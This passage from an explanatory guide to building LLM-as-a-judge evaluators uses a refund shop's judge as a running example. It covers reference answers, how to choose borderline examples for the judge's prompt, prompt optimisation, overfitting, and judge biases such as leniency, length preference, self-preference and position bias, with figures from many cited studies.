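Even a sensible critique is weak evidence about how the judge works. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to mark the passages that made a document relevant to a search. The models often marked different passages than people had, especially when only a small part of a long document was relevant.

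### Reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer that the judge can compare with the output. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges needed both reference answers and descriptions of the scores to match human ratings well. But Kumar and colleagues found that, on news summaries, a judge given only a reference summary did no better than one given nothing to compare the output with (0.552 versus 0.565 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5).

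Reference answers may be incomplete, even for factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), 5 of 624 answers graded against references were wrongly passed and 66 were wrongly failed, mostly because the references omitted acceptable answers. The prompt also has to explain what the reference is for. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that adding a reference with little guidance brings only modest gains.

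A judge may also ignore a reference answer that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference. The judges' reliability dropped sharply, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix the problem.

The refund shop supplies its policy instead of a model reply, but the last finding may apply here too. If most shops in the model's training data allow 60 days, the judge may be too lenient with a request made on day 41, so the development set should include requests made just after the deadline.

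### One criterion per call or several

If the shop adds criteria for tone and accuracy, it can send each to the judge separately or put them all in one prompt. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, checks 15 criteria per task in 15 separate calls, so that the judge can't offset a failure on one with success on another. Grading criteria together risks a halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the grades for others. It is unclear whether models are worse than people in this respect. *LLM Judges as Raters* at first found more halo in LLM judges than in some trained essay markers, but the comparison reversed when both scored the same traits on the same scale.

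Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading all criteria together with grading them separately, using three judges on each of the nine sets. Only four of the 27 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. Grading all criteria together improved accuracy by about 6 points for two judges on learners' essays. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for one judge on answers to users' questions and by 4.5 points for another on chatbot replies. No judge's accuracy changed by a statistically distinguishable amount on the two sets with yes/no criteria.

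Using a separate call for each criterion required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges, because the model has to write a verdict on every criterion either way. For a handful of criteria, separate calls seem worth the extra cost, mainly because the shop can then revise one criterion without affecting the others.

### Choosing a model and repeating the call

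Husain uses the most powerful model his budget allows as a judge, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend cheaper models. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten models under twelve combinations of prompt and scale, no single model was always best. Five different models came first for rating sentiment and six for rating toxicity.

The models' average accuracy on the exam answers differed by only 1.2 points, but they made very different kinds of errors. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a correct answer that it rejected, and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong answer that it accepted. Two judges that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous questions. The refund shop should try two or three models on its development set and compare their sensitivity and specificity.

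The same model can also give different verdicts on the same request. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent each request twice, between 7% and 14% of the verdicts changed, though only about 5% did on yes/no questions about chemistry answers. Taking the majority of three or five runs reduces this noise. *INSTAJUDGE* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) reports that combining five runs improved agreement with people by 6% on average in a test with GPT-4o. Repetition can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, so it is most useful for borderline replies.

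### Reading the probabilities of "pass" and "fail"

Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. If the evaluator can read the probabilities of "pass" and "fail", a single call shows how close the decision was. The shop could then fail every reply whose probability of passing is below 0.8, which would catch more bad promises but also raise more false alarms.

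There are two obstacles to using the judge's probability of "fail" to measure how borderline a reply is. Saha and colleagues could get probabilities from open models but only a yes or no from closed ones. Written reasoning also distorts the probability, because after a critique that ends "this promises a forbidden refund", the probability of "fail" will be close to 1 however doubtful the case was. Running the judge several times avoids both problems, since the share of runs in which it passes a reply also measures how borderline the reply is.

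Some newer systems, called "decision models", return only probabilities, with no written critique. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. On the two sets with yes/no criteria, when a criterion that was met was paired at random with one that wasn't, Jev gave the met criterion a higher probability 80% to 86% of the time. It was about as accurate as the three LLM judges, which cost at least 16 times as much. However, Jev was sometimes wrong even when it gave high confidence. On HealthBench's medical criteria, the LLM judges repeated its most confident mistakes in 32 of 36 verdicts, so asking one of them for a second opinion would have caught few of these.

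### Automatic prompt optimisation

Software can also revise the prompt. DSPy has a language model propose alternative instructions and sets of examples, scores combinations of them on labelled outputs, and keeps the best. AdalFlow has a model criticise the judge's wrong verdicts and rewrite the prompt accordingly. Husain has had little success with such tools and edits the prompt by hand.

Jang and Silavong, of J.P. Morgan Chase, had more success. Their InstaJudge library combines both tools with a new way of choosing human-labelled examples, and usually needs 20 to 50 labels. They tested it with GPT-4o on data from four business applications, including a banking chatbot. Optimising the instructions alone improved agreement with human graders by 27% on average, and also using their method to choose examples raised the gain to 64%.

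These are relative gains, which look large when the starting point is low. One correlation rose almost sixfold, from 0.045 to 0.261, but was still weak. Optimisation brought no improvement on the task with the longest inputs, which was judging whether retrieved documents were sufficient to answer a question.

Very small training sets didn't help on JudgeBench, a public test in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Training on 30 examples raised accuracy on knowledge questions from 36% to 57%. But with only six examples, accuracy stayed at 50% on coding questions and fell from 40% to 33% on maths questions, which is about two more wrong answers.

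An optimised prompt can work on new material. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked judges to compare expert-written sections of academic papers with model-written versions, and the judges preferred the model-written versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Criteria optimised on a training set of expert sections reversed this preference on other papers. But the optimisation rewarded criteria for ranking human writing higher, so the criteria may partly detect human style instead of quality.

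### Fitting the prompt to the development set

Keeping a revision because it raised the score also fits the prompt to quirks of the development set. Suppose the refund shop tries 20 wordings that would each agree with people on 88% of replies in the long run. On 100 development replies, chance moves each score by about 3 points. If the wordings made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would get about 94% despite being no better than the rest. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an optimiser may try hundreds of versions, which increases it.

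People also overfit when they add a rule for each mistake the judge makes. The rule "Fail any reply that says 'leave it with me'" would correct the judge's label on one development reply, but it would also make the judge wrongly fail "Leave it with me and I'll forward your message to the returns team". A rule about what the customer would expect gives the right label for both replies.

Jang and Silavong guarded against overfitting with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled data into five parts, optimised the prompt on four and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test. The shop can do the same with its 100 development replies to check whether a new wording is really better. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) was stricter and fixed its one-sentence criteria before collecting any results. The refund shop can't do that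 because it learns its criterion from the replies, but it can fix the whole prompt, including the examples, and the model before running the judge on the 200 test replies.

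## Borderline cases as examples in the judge's prompt

The refund judge's prompt has a slot for graded examples, which the shop can fill from its 100 development replies. The two annotators disagreed about the labels for 12 of these. There is a good argument for taking most of the examples from those 12, once someone has settled their labels. The experimental support is weaker, because most of the studies used older models, tested tasks other than judging, or changed several things at once.

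### Why borderline examples are more informative

An example in the judge's prompt is most useful where the instructions leave the verdict open. For clear cases, the written criterion is enough. If a customer asks for a refund 41 days after delivery and the assistant replies "I've approved your refund", a judge with the policy in its prompt should fail the reply even without an example.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much information an example gives the judge. If the judge assigns probability p to the label that people chose, learning that label provides −log₂ p bits. That is 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 2.3 bits when p is 0.2. By this measure, one borderline example with p = 0.5 provides about as much information as 70 clear ones with p = 0.99.

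The measure also tends to pick out annotators' mistakes, since a wrong label is surprising too. An evaluator who picks examples only because the judge disagreed with their labels will collect mislabelled replies along with the hard ones.

Judges make many of their errors on borderline cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models hold their position or give in when challenged, compared a judge with human labels on 152 items. Most disagreements were about partial capitulation, and few were between a full hold and a full capitulation. People also disagreed about partial capitulation, and examples in the prompt can't teach the judge a standard that people haven't agreed on. On 30 items that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.395 between the people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge.

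Borderline examples also can't fix every error. On the refund shop's test set, the judge makes 10 of its 24 errors on the disputed replies, which are only 12% of all replies. The other 14 are on replies that both annotators labelled the same way, and borderline examples may not help much with those.

### A pair from the development set

The assistant sent both of these replies to customers who had asked for a refund on unused goods 41 days after delivery. The annotators disagreed about each reply, and the customer service director settled both disagreements with the ruling on implied promises.

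| Reply | Verdict | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| "You should get your money back within a week." | Fail | "You should get your money back" leads this customer to expect a refund, but the request came 11 days too late. "Should" makes the timing uncertain, not the refund. The reply would pass if it left open whether the shop will approve the return. |
| "Most customers are paid within a week once the return is approved." | Pass | "Once the return is approved" makes payment depend on a decision that nobody has made yet. The reply gives the usual waiting time for approved returns. It would fail if it told this customer to expect approval. |

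Each critique explains why the reply doesn't get the other label. A critique that only said "this promises a refund" would be correct for the failed reply, but it wouldn't show the judge how to interpret the word "should".

The failed reply alone would not show how far the rule extends, so the judge might fail every reply that mentions payment within a week. The passing reply rules this out, but on its own it might make the judge too lenient.

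Even with the pair, a judge could think the difference that matters is that one reply addresses "you" and the other talks about "most customers". A second pair can reverse this, so that "Most customers in your position get their money back within a week" fails and "You'll have your money within a week if the returns team approves this" passes. Twelve disputed replies will seldom include a suitable counterpart, so the director may have to write one by changing a few words in a real reply. Both annotators should then label it as they would any other reply.

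### How one extreme example changed a classifier

Examples also affect verdicts on cases that don't resemble them. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) asked Google language models whether online comments broke a policy against toxic language. The prompt contained the policy and a few graded comments, each with an explanation, the clause it broke and the offending words.

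When Mittal and colleagues added one extremely abusive comment to the prompt as another example of toxicity, the model flagged 1,166 of 5,000 comments, down from 1,441. In ordinary machine learning, adding examples of a class usually makes a classifier predict that class more often. The researchers think that a language model instead treats the examples as typical of their class, so it overlooks mild violations if every example is severe.

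If they are right, a shop whose only examples of "fail" are blatant promises may get a judge that misses implied ones. Including a borderline failure should make the judge stricter, which is another reason to balance it with a borderline pass.

This result comes from adding only one comment, though, and Mittal and colleagues give no accuracy for the changed prompt. The 275 comments that were no longer flagged may have been missed violations or corrected false alarms. The starting figure of 1,441 flagged comments is also puzzling, because the test set was half toxic and the error rates reported for the original prompt imply about 2,350.

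The same paper has firmer evidence that examples change how strict the judge is. When the prompt included examples rather than only the policy, the judge caught 77.4% of the toxic comments instead of 73.1%, but cleared 83.5% of the harmless ones instead of 87.0%. The average of the two rates rose only slightly, from 80.1% to 80.5%.

### Choosing examples that the model gets wrong

Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) tested hard examples more systematically in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Google's Flan-PaLM 2 sort film reviews into five levels of sentiment, Reddit comments into 28 emotional categories and sexist posts into four types. The usual method at the time was to retrieve the labelled texts most similar to each new text, and Gao and colleagues added filters to this method.

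For each new text, they found the two labels that the model considered most likely, such as "love" and "joy" for "Ok! I like making friends". They then kept only similar texts whose correct label was one of those two as examples, which raised the macro F1 score by 1.5 points on average over retrieval by similarity alone. The gain rose to 2.2 points when they also required that the model had misclassified the similar text without any examples in its prompt, and to 2.6 points when its wrong answer also had to be the other of the two labels.

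The best examples were therefore ones that the model had misclassified near the boundary in question. But most of this method has no equivalent for pass/fail labels. With only two labels, the two most likely are always "pass" and "fail", so the filter on correct labels removes nothing. Any example the model got wrong also passes the filter on wrong answers. Only the requirement that the model misclassified the example remains, and it added 0.7 points on average and nothing for the larger model.

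Part of the gain may also come from copying, since a model tends to repeat the labels of examples that resemble the text it is judging. With the filters, 44.2% of the examples had the same correct label as that text, compared with 30.9% under plain retrieval, so the prompt contained the right answer more often.

Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *MarginSel*. They asked a model to list every label that might apply to a text, then chose examples for which it had produced the same list. The approach borrows from support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends only on the training cases closest to it. The method improved F1 scores by 2 to 7 points compared with random examples.

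The main results cover four small open models, three text-classification tasks and five prompt sizes from 2 to 10 examples, for 60 comparisons in total. Prompts with only hard examples beat random examples in 49 of them, but beat the examples most similar to the new case in only 15. Hard examples should have had the largest advantage on the task with the most ambiguous labels, recognising distorted patterns of thinking in patients' messages, but they lost to similar ones in 16 of 20 comparisons there. A mixture of hard and similar examples did better in many cases. Hard examples thus seem better than random ones, at least for small models, but similarity to the new case also matters.

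### GUIDE: similar answers with different grades

The study closest to the refund shop's problem is about grading school work. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE, a method that searches for a good set of graded answers to put in the grading model's prompt. It looks for boundary pairs, which are pairs of very similar answers with different grades.

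To find these pairs, a separate model converts each answer and its explanation into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. Two answers form a boundary pair if their grades differ and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The search starts with random sets of examples. It then modifies the best set so far, for example by adding an answer that forms a pair with one already in the set, or by replacing an answer with the other one in its pair. In each round, it tries 32 sets of 4 to 16 examples and scores each set on a validation sample of answers graded by people.

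Between rounds, a language model writes new explanations for the training answers, using the best set so far as a guide. For an answer that earned 1 out of 2, the model must explain "why this deserves a 1 (not a 0 or 2)", including what is missing for a 2. After five rounds, the best set becomes a fixed part of the prompt. The search costs about $5 to $8 per exam question.

Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE with GPT-4o-mini on chemistry answers, on teachers' answers about mathematics teaching and on physics answers. The first two used grades of 0, 1 or 2, and the physics answers were marked "met" or "not met" on each of 11 points. These are the shares of grades that matched the human ones:

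| Examples in the prompt | Chemistry | Teacher education | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples supplied, with no search | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The most similar answers, retrieved each time | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| BRIDGE, a search for accuracy alone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GUIDE | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Among these studies, GUIDE provides the best published support for including boundary pairs in a grader's prompt. It gained 11 points on chemistry and 12 on teacher education over plain examples. The critiques in the refund example follow GUIDE's advice to argue against the neighbouring grade.

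### How much of the gain comes from boundary pairs

Much of GUIDE's advantage over plain examples probably comes from searching. It scored 160 sets of examples on human-marked answers and kept the best, while the plain examples weren't selected this way. BRIDGE, an earlier method, also searches for an accurate set but doesn't look for boundary pairs. It improved on plain examples by 7 points in both chemistry and teacher education, compared with GUIDE's 11 and 12, which leaves 4 or 5 points for everything new in GUIDE.

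Those 4 or 5 points are uncertain because each test set was a fifth of the data, or about 33 to 47 answers per task on these two subjects. The four tasks together had about 140 grades in one subject and 185 in the other, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone.

The physics result is also unclear, because Chu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 and an error rate of 0.19 for BRIDGE. With only two possible marks, these must add up to 1. If the accuracy is right, GUIDE was ahead by 2 points. If the error rate is right, BRIDGE's accuracy was 0.81 and GUIDE was ahead by 11 points. The discrepancy matters because physics was the only subject with the equivalent of pass/fail labels.

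It is also unclear whether boundary pairs produced any remaining advantage. GUIDE gave them a weight of at most 0.15 when scoring a set, compared with 0.25 to 1 for accuracy. They had more influence in other ways, because the search was designed to propose sets that contained them and to choose the set with more of them when two were equally accurate. Such ties are common on a validation sample of 40 answers. GUIDE also changed the explanations along with the selection. Chu and colleagues mention experiments that separate the components but print no results from them.

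The GUIDE paper also reports fewer errors between adjacent grades, and treats this as evidence that GUIDE clarifies the boundaries. But with every method, nearly all the errors were off by exactly one grade. Fewer adjacent errors therefore just means higher accuracy, and doesn't show that the improvement was concentrated on borderline answers.

### Borderline examples for pass/fail judges

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) gave borderline examples to pass/fail judges. They asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights and had two experts label whether each answer aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four inexpensive models then judged 3,356 of the answers, excluding those the experts had called partially aligned. One prompt contained instructions but no examples, and another added four examples, with one clear and one borderline case for each label.

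Treating "aligned" as a pass gives the following rates:

| Judge | Sensitivity, no examples | Sensitivity, four examples | Specificity, no examples | Specificity, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Fanar | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Three of the judges became slightly more lenient, and their overall accuracy changed little. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed three quarters of the violations, became much stricter and more accurate, although it still missed more than half. It also refused to judge about a third of the answers. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict the judges were.

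They also ran the judges on 711 partially aligned answers. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini failed 62.3% of these and Fanar passed 90.8%. The pass rate minus the fail rate was −25 points for GPT-4o-mini and +82 for Fanar. With two borderline examples in the prompt, the figures were −18 and +52, so the gap narrowed from 106 points to 70, but the judges still applied very different standards.

This test of boundary pairs had limitations. The borderline examples were answers the experts had originally called partially aligned, so either label was arguably defensible. The judges returned a label and a rating but no critique. No condition used clear examples alone, so the results don't show whether borderline examples helped more than clear ones would have. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger current judges may benefit less from examples or use them better.

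### When examples make a judge worse

Adding examples doesn't reliably help. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) added four random examples to the prompts of four judges on five tasks. Agreement with people rose in 14 of the 20 judge-task pairs and fell in 6. On a task about chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.66, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.65 to 0.55. The examples helped all four judges rate summaries, probably by showing how people used the rating scale.

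Examples without reasoning may lead a model to reason less. In *MedUPS* (2026), a benchmark of uncommon medical cases, five examples that gave only the answer lowered the diagnostic accuracy of nearly every model, including both frontier models. The drop was largest for models that reasoned most without examples, which suggests that they imitated the short answers. The study tested diagnosis, not judging, and didn't test examples with reasoning. But Mittal and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction. When they removed the explanations and quoted evidence from their prompt, its average accuracy on toxic and harmless comments fell from 80.5% to 78.6%. The refund judge's examples should therefore include critiques.

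The balance of accepted and rejected examples also affects the judge's decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four examples in the prompt. With two acceptances and two rejections, the judge accepted about 55% of answers on one dataset, close to the human rate of 56.5%. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86.0%, wrongly accepting 66 of 200 answers and wrongly rejecting 7. With the same examples, it accepted 83.0% of answers on a second dataset, where people accepted 63.5%.

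Using three rejections and one acceptance as examples did not cause a matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already inclined to accept, so the extra acceptances reinforced this tendency, while the extra rejections could only offset it. However, only one set of examples had more acceptances than rejections, and it also had a different mix of question types. Even with balanced examples, the judge agreed poorly with people on individual answers. Using equal numbers of passes and failures still makes sense, because it takes no extra work and boundary pairs are balanced by design.

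This result is compatible with the Google experiment, in which adding an example of toxicity reduced the number of toxic verdicts, because the two studies changed different things. Ahmad and colleagues varied how many examples had each label, while Mittal and colleagues added one example that was far more extreme than the rest. Both an uneven mix of labels and an unusually extreme example can skew a judge's verdicts.

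The order of the examples used to matter a lot. Ahmad and colleagues cite 2022 research in which reordering them changed accuracy by up to 30 points. But when Gao and colleagues shuffled theirs three times, the scores typically varied by less than one point. The shop can alternate passes and failures, then try a few orders on the development set to check that the verdicts are stable.

A wrong label does the most damage when the example closely resembles the text being judged. In earlier work that Gao and colleagues discuss, giving examples random labels often made little difference to a model's accuracy, but lowered it when the examples were similar to the text being labelled. Borderline examples are chosen to resemble replies that are difficult for the judge, so their labels need particular care.

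Examples written by a model are especially risky. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had a model write borderline cases for a chosen label and trained small classifiers on them. A classifier reached an accuracy of 0.85 on human-labelled data when several models had debated each label and sent doubtful cases back for rewriting, but only 0.58 without this check and 0.53 when one model reviewed its own cases. Training a classifier is different from prompting a judge, but a model that mislabels the borderline cases it writes will do so for either purpose. If the shop asks a model to write counterparts for its pairs, people should label them from scratch.

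### Fixed or retrieved examples

The shop can show the judge the same examples every time or retrieve the most similar ones from a labelled collection for each new reply. Retrieval is appealing because, for a reply that says "leave it with me", the prompt would include earlier verdicts on the same phrase.

Retrieving similar examples for each case has had mixed results. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, retrieved examples beat a fixed set by about 1.5 points on the larger model and by less than half a point on the smaller one. The smaller model did best with no examples, unless the researchers filtered them. On chemistry answers, Chu and colleagues found that retrieval scored 11 points lower than a fixed set. Students who misunderstand an idea often use the same words as students who understand it, so the most similar answer may have a different grade. *Easier to Judge than to Find*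 (2026) describes the value of choosing examples separately for each case as "highly query dependent" and proposes doing so only where it is likely to help.

A fixed set suits the refund shop better because a retriever would have little to choose from, given one narrow criterion and 12 disputed development replies. A fixed set also applies the same stated standard to every customer. The shop can measure the judge's error rates once and report them, whereas with retrieval every addition to the collection changes the judge. Retrieval makes more sense for a criterion that covers many separate topics, such as compliance with a long staff handbook, because six examples can't represent them all.

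### Choosing examples for the refund judge

The shop first settles the labels of its 12 disputed development replies. Suppose three disagreements came from slips, six from gaps in the guidelines that the director's rulings have since filled, and three from replies for which either label is defensible. The six replies covered by a ruling are the best candidates for examples in the prompt. The last three should be left out, because their labels are only conventions and the judge might generalise from a distinction that nobody meant to make.

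The director then builds two pairs, each with a pass and a fail that differ as little as possible. The pairs should cover different problems. Husain warns against examples that are too similar, and two pairs about payment "within a week" would leave other kinds of implied promise unexplained. One pair could be about payment times and the other about phrases such as "leave it with me".

Two clear examples, one pass and one failure, complete the set. They show the judge the expected form of an answer and make it less likely to treat borderline wording as typical. Clear replies that the judge gets wrong are good choices. The pass could be a mistaken refusal, which meets this criterion even though the customer was entitled to a refund, and the failure could be an outright promise on day 41. The prompt then has three passes and three failures. There is little reason to use many more, since Gao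 and colleagues found that eight examples did no better on average than four.

None of these replies may appear in the test set, because the judge would then have the answer in its prompt. Even when the development and test sets are kept separate, near-copies can appear in both, since an assistant often sends the same sentence to many customers. A program can compare the examples with the test replies and flag near-copies without anyone reading the test set. If it finds one, the shop should replace the example and keep the test reply, so that the test set remains a random sample.

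To find out whether the borderline examples help, the shop compares them with six typical ones. Both sets need equal numbers of passes and failures and equally detailed critiques, or the comparison will have the same problem as GUIDE's. A prompt with no examples is also worth testing. One draw of typical examples may be unusually good or bad, so the shop should try several. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four.

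The comparison needs replies that appear in neither prompt, and the shop can't use its 200 test replies to choose between prompts. It also needs many more borderline replies than a random sample provides. If annotators disagree about 12% of replies, the shop would have to label more than 800 random ones to find 100 borderline cases. Labelling the replies on which several models disagree takes much less work, but it over-represents replies that are hard for models.

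Suppose the shop collects 100 clear and 100 borderline replies in this way, and gets these invented results:

| Examples in the prompt | Errors on 100 clear replies | Errors on 100 borderline replies | Expected errors per 100 live replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 53 | 14.3 |
| Six typical examples | 7 | 52 | 12.4 |
| Two boundary pairs and two clear examples | 8 | 41 | 12.0 |

The last column assumes that 12% of live replies are borderline, so the figure for the boundary pairs is 0.88 × 8 + 0.12 × 41 = 12.0. Compared with typical examples, the boundary pairs led to 11 fewer errors on the borderline replies but only 0.4 fewer per 100 live replies. If they had caused two extra errors on the clear replies instead of one, they would have been slightly worse overall. The shop counts errors on clear and borderline replies separately because a single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off.

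Anyone comparing the two prompts should also check whether the improvement could be due to chance. Suppose that on 25 of the borderline replies only one prompt leads to the correct label, and that it is the prompt with boundary pairs on 18 of them and the prompt with typical examples on 7. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. A difference of one error on the clear replies is not evidence that either prompt is better.

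Finally, the shop should check whether the remaining errors are missed promises or false alarms. If the boundary pairs reduce missed promises but increase false alarms, they may only have made the judge stricter, which the shop could have done by changing a sentence in the instructions. The shop has to repeat the comparison whenever it switches to a new judge model, since the same kind of examples that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash made GPT-4o worse.

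## How LLM judges go wrong

A refund judge with clear instructions and well-chosen examples will still make mistakes. Some are random, and running the judge again may correct them. Others follow a pattern, such as passing long replies too easily, and recur on every similar reply.

### Leniency and strictness

An LLM judge can be too lenient, passing outputs that people would fail, or too strict. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found severe leniency in 14 language models that checked feedback on 366 student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If those rates were exactly 96% and 25%, a judge would pass about 92% of the outputs from a system whose outputs are valid 80% of the time.

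One judge can also be much stricter than others. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) used three judges to check 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing a YouTube video. Each judge compared the claims with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Across medical, economic and general questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims, compared with 3.8% to 6.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.7% to 6.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

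The gap comes mostly from overstatement, which GPT-5.2 gave as the reason for 60% to 66% of its rejections, compared with 6% to 18% for the other two judges. One human annotator, who labelled 102 claims, accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello interpret these as borderline overstatements. Grok was more often too lenient than too strict by this annotator's standard, accepting 14 claims that the annotator rejected and rejecting 6 that the annotator accepted. This annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 on 82% of claims, while a second annotator, who labelled different claims, agreed with it on 94%, so GPT-5.2 may be too strict by one person's standard and about right by another's.

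Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also found that 16 models differed in how harshly they graded the severity of failures. It points out that these differences matter when a score determines which failures trigger an alert or a human review.

If human labels show that the refund judge is lenient about one type of promise, the shop can add a rule or a boundary pair for it. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps less, because they may all be biased in the same direction. In the study of student programs, a "minority veto" worked better. Rejecting an output when at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it cut the maximum error to 2.8%, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the Singapore research centre behind the study. A statistical correction fitted to five sets of human labels cut the maximum error to 1.2%, but the labels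 took about 200 hours to produce.

### Preference for length and polish

Judges sometimes reward an output for being long, confident or neatly formatted when the criterion has nothing to do with these qualities. Researchers usually measure this bias in pairwise comparisons, and recent results conflict.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. This is suspiciously close to zero. Better answers are often longer because they are more complete, so even an unbiased judge should usually show some correlation.

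Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash clearly preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference). Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five models usually chose a complete answer over one that had been cut off, so they weren't judging on length alone. Formatting had a larger effect, with a bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of headings and lists over plain prose. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

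Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), from a company that sells access to models, suggests that no single correction for length will work. When judges chose among sets of research queries, the winners averaged 1,617 tokens (word fragments) and the losers 1,908. When they chose among checks of such queries, the winners were longer, averaging 1,565 tokens against 1,375. Fronset calls this a length bias that varies by task, but there were no human labels to check the judges' choices against, so the winners may have been better.

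To test a pass/fail judge, the shop can have someone rewrite labelled replies from the development set at twice the length, or with headings and bullet points, without changing what they promise. Any change in the verdict is an error. The shop should also run the judge twice on the original replies, because some verdicts change between runs anyway.

A narrow criterion limits this bias, and a program can strip formatting before the judge sees a reply. Debiasing steps can also help, though more for some models than others. The most effective of Soumik's nine strategies raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

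Text in a graded output can also sway the judge's verdict, so evaluators should not assume the judge treats it only as material to grade.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

An LLM judge may favour outputs from its own model or from related ones. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges of search results significantly favoured those ranked by language models.

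Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. But the size of the effect varies. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters grade the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

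When an LLM judge prefers its own answers, it is hard to tell favouritism from a correct preference for better work. *IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes an informal experiment that avoided this problem by using answers whose correctness a program could calculate. Only two of the ten models favoured their own mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano passed 42% of its own planted errors and GPT-5.4 mini passed 38%, while other judges passed 12%. These percentages are rough because the experiment included only 400 verdicts on wrong answers.

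In a pass/fail judge, favouritism would appear as extra leniency towards related models. The shop can check for it by having people label replies from two model families, then comparing how often the judge passes bad replies from each. Comparing overall pass rates wouldn't be enough, since one family may write better replies. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the assistant, but checking the judge against human labels matters more, because an unrelated judge can be worse for other reasons.

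### Order in pairwise comparisons

When a judge compares two outputs, swapping their order can change the winner. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies where this happened in 25% to 50% of comparisons. In newer models, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap. They also measured position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts favoring one position departs from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A judge that picks at random on close pairs has a high flip rate but little position bias.

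Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen's choice of position was therefore up to 19 percentage points away from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, so recent, expensive models can still have this bias.

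Position bias also seems to depend on the prompt and the questions. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Soumik found at most 0.04 in a group of models that included it.

The refund judge grades one reply at a time, so there is no order to swap. If the shop later compares two versions of the assistant for tone, it should judge every pair in both orders, counting a win only if the same reply wins both times and a tie otherwise.

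### Different verdicts on repeated runs

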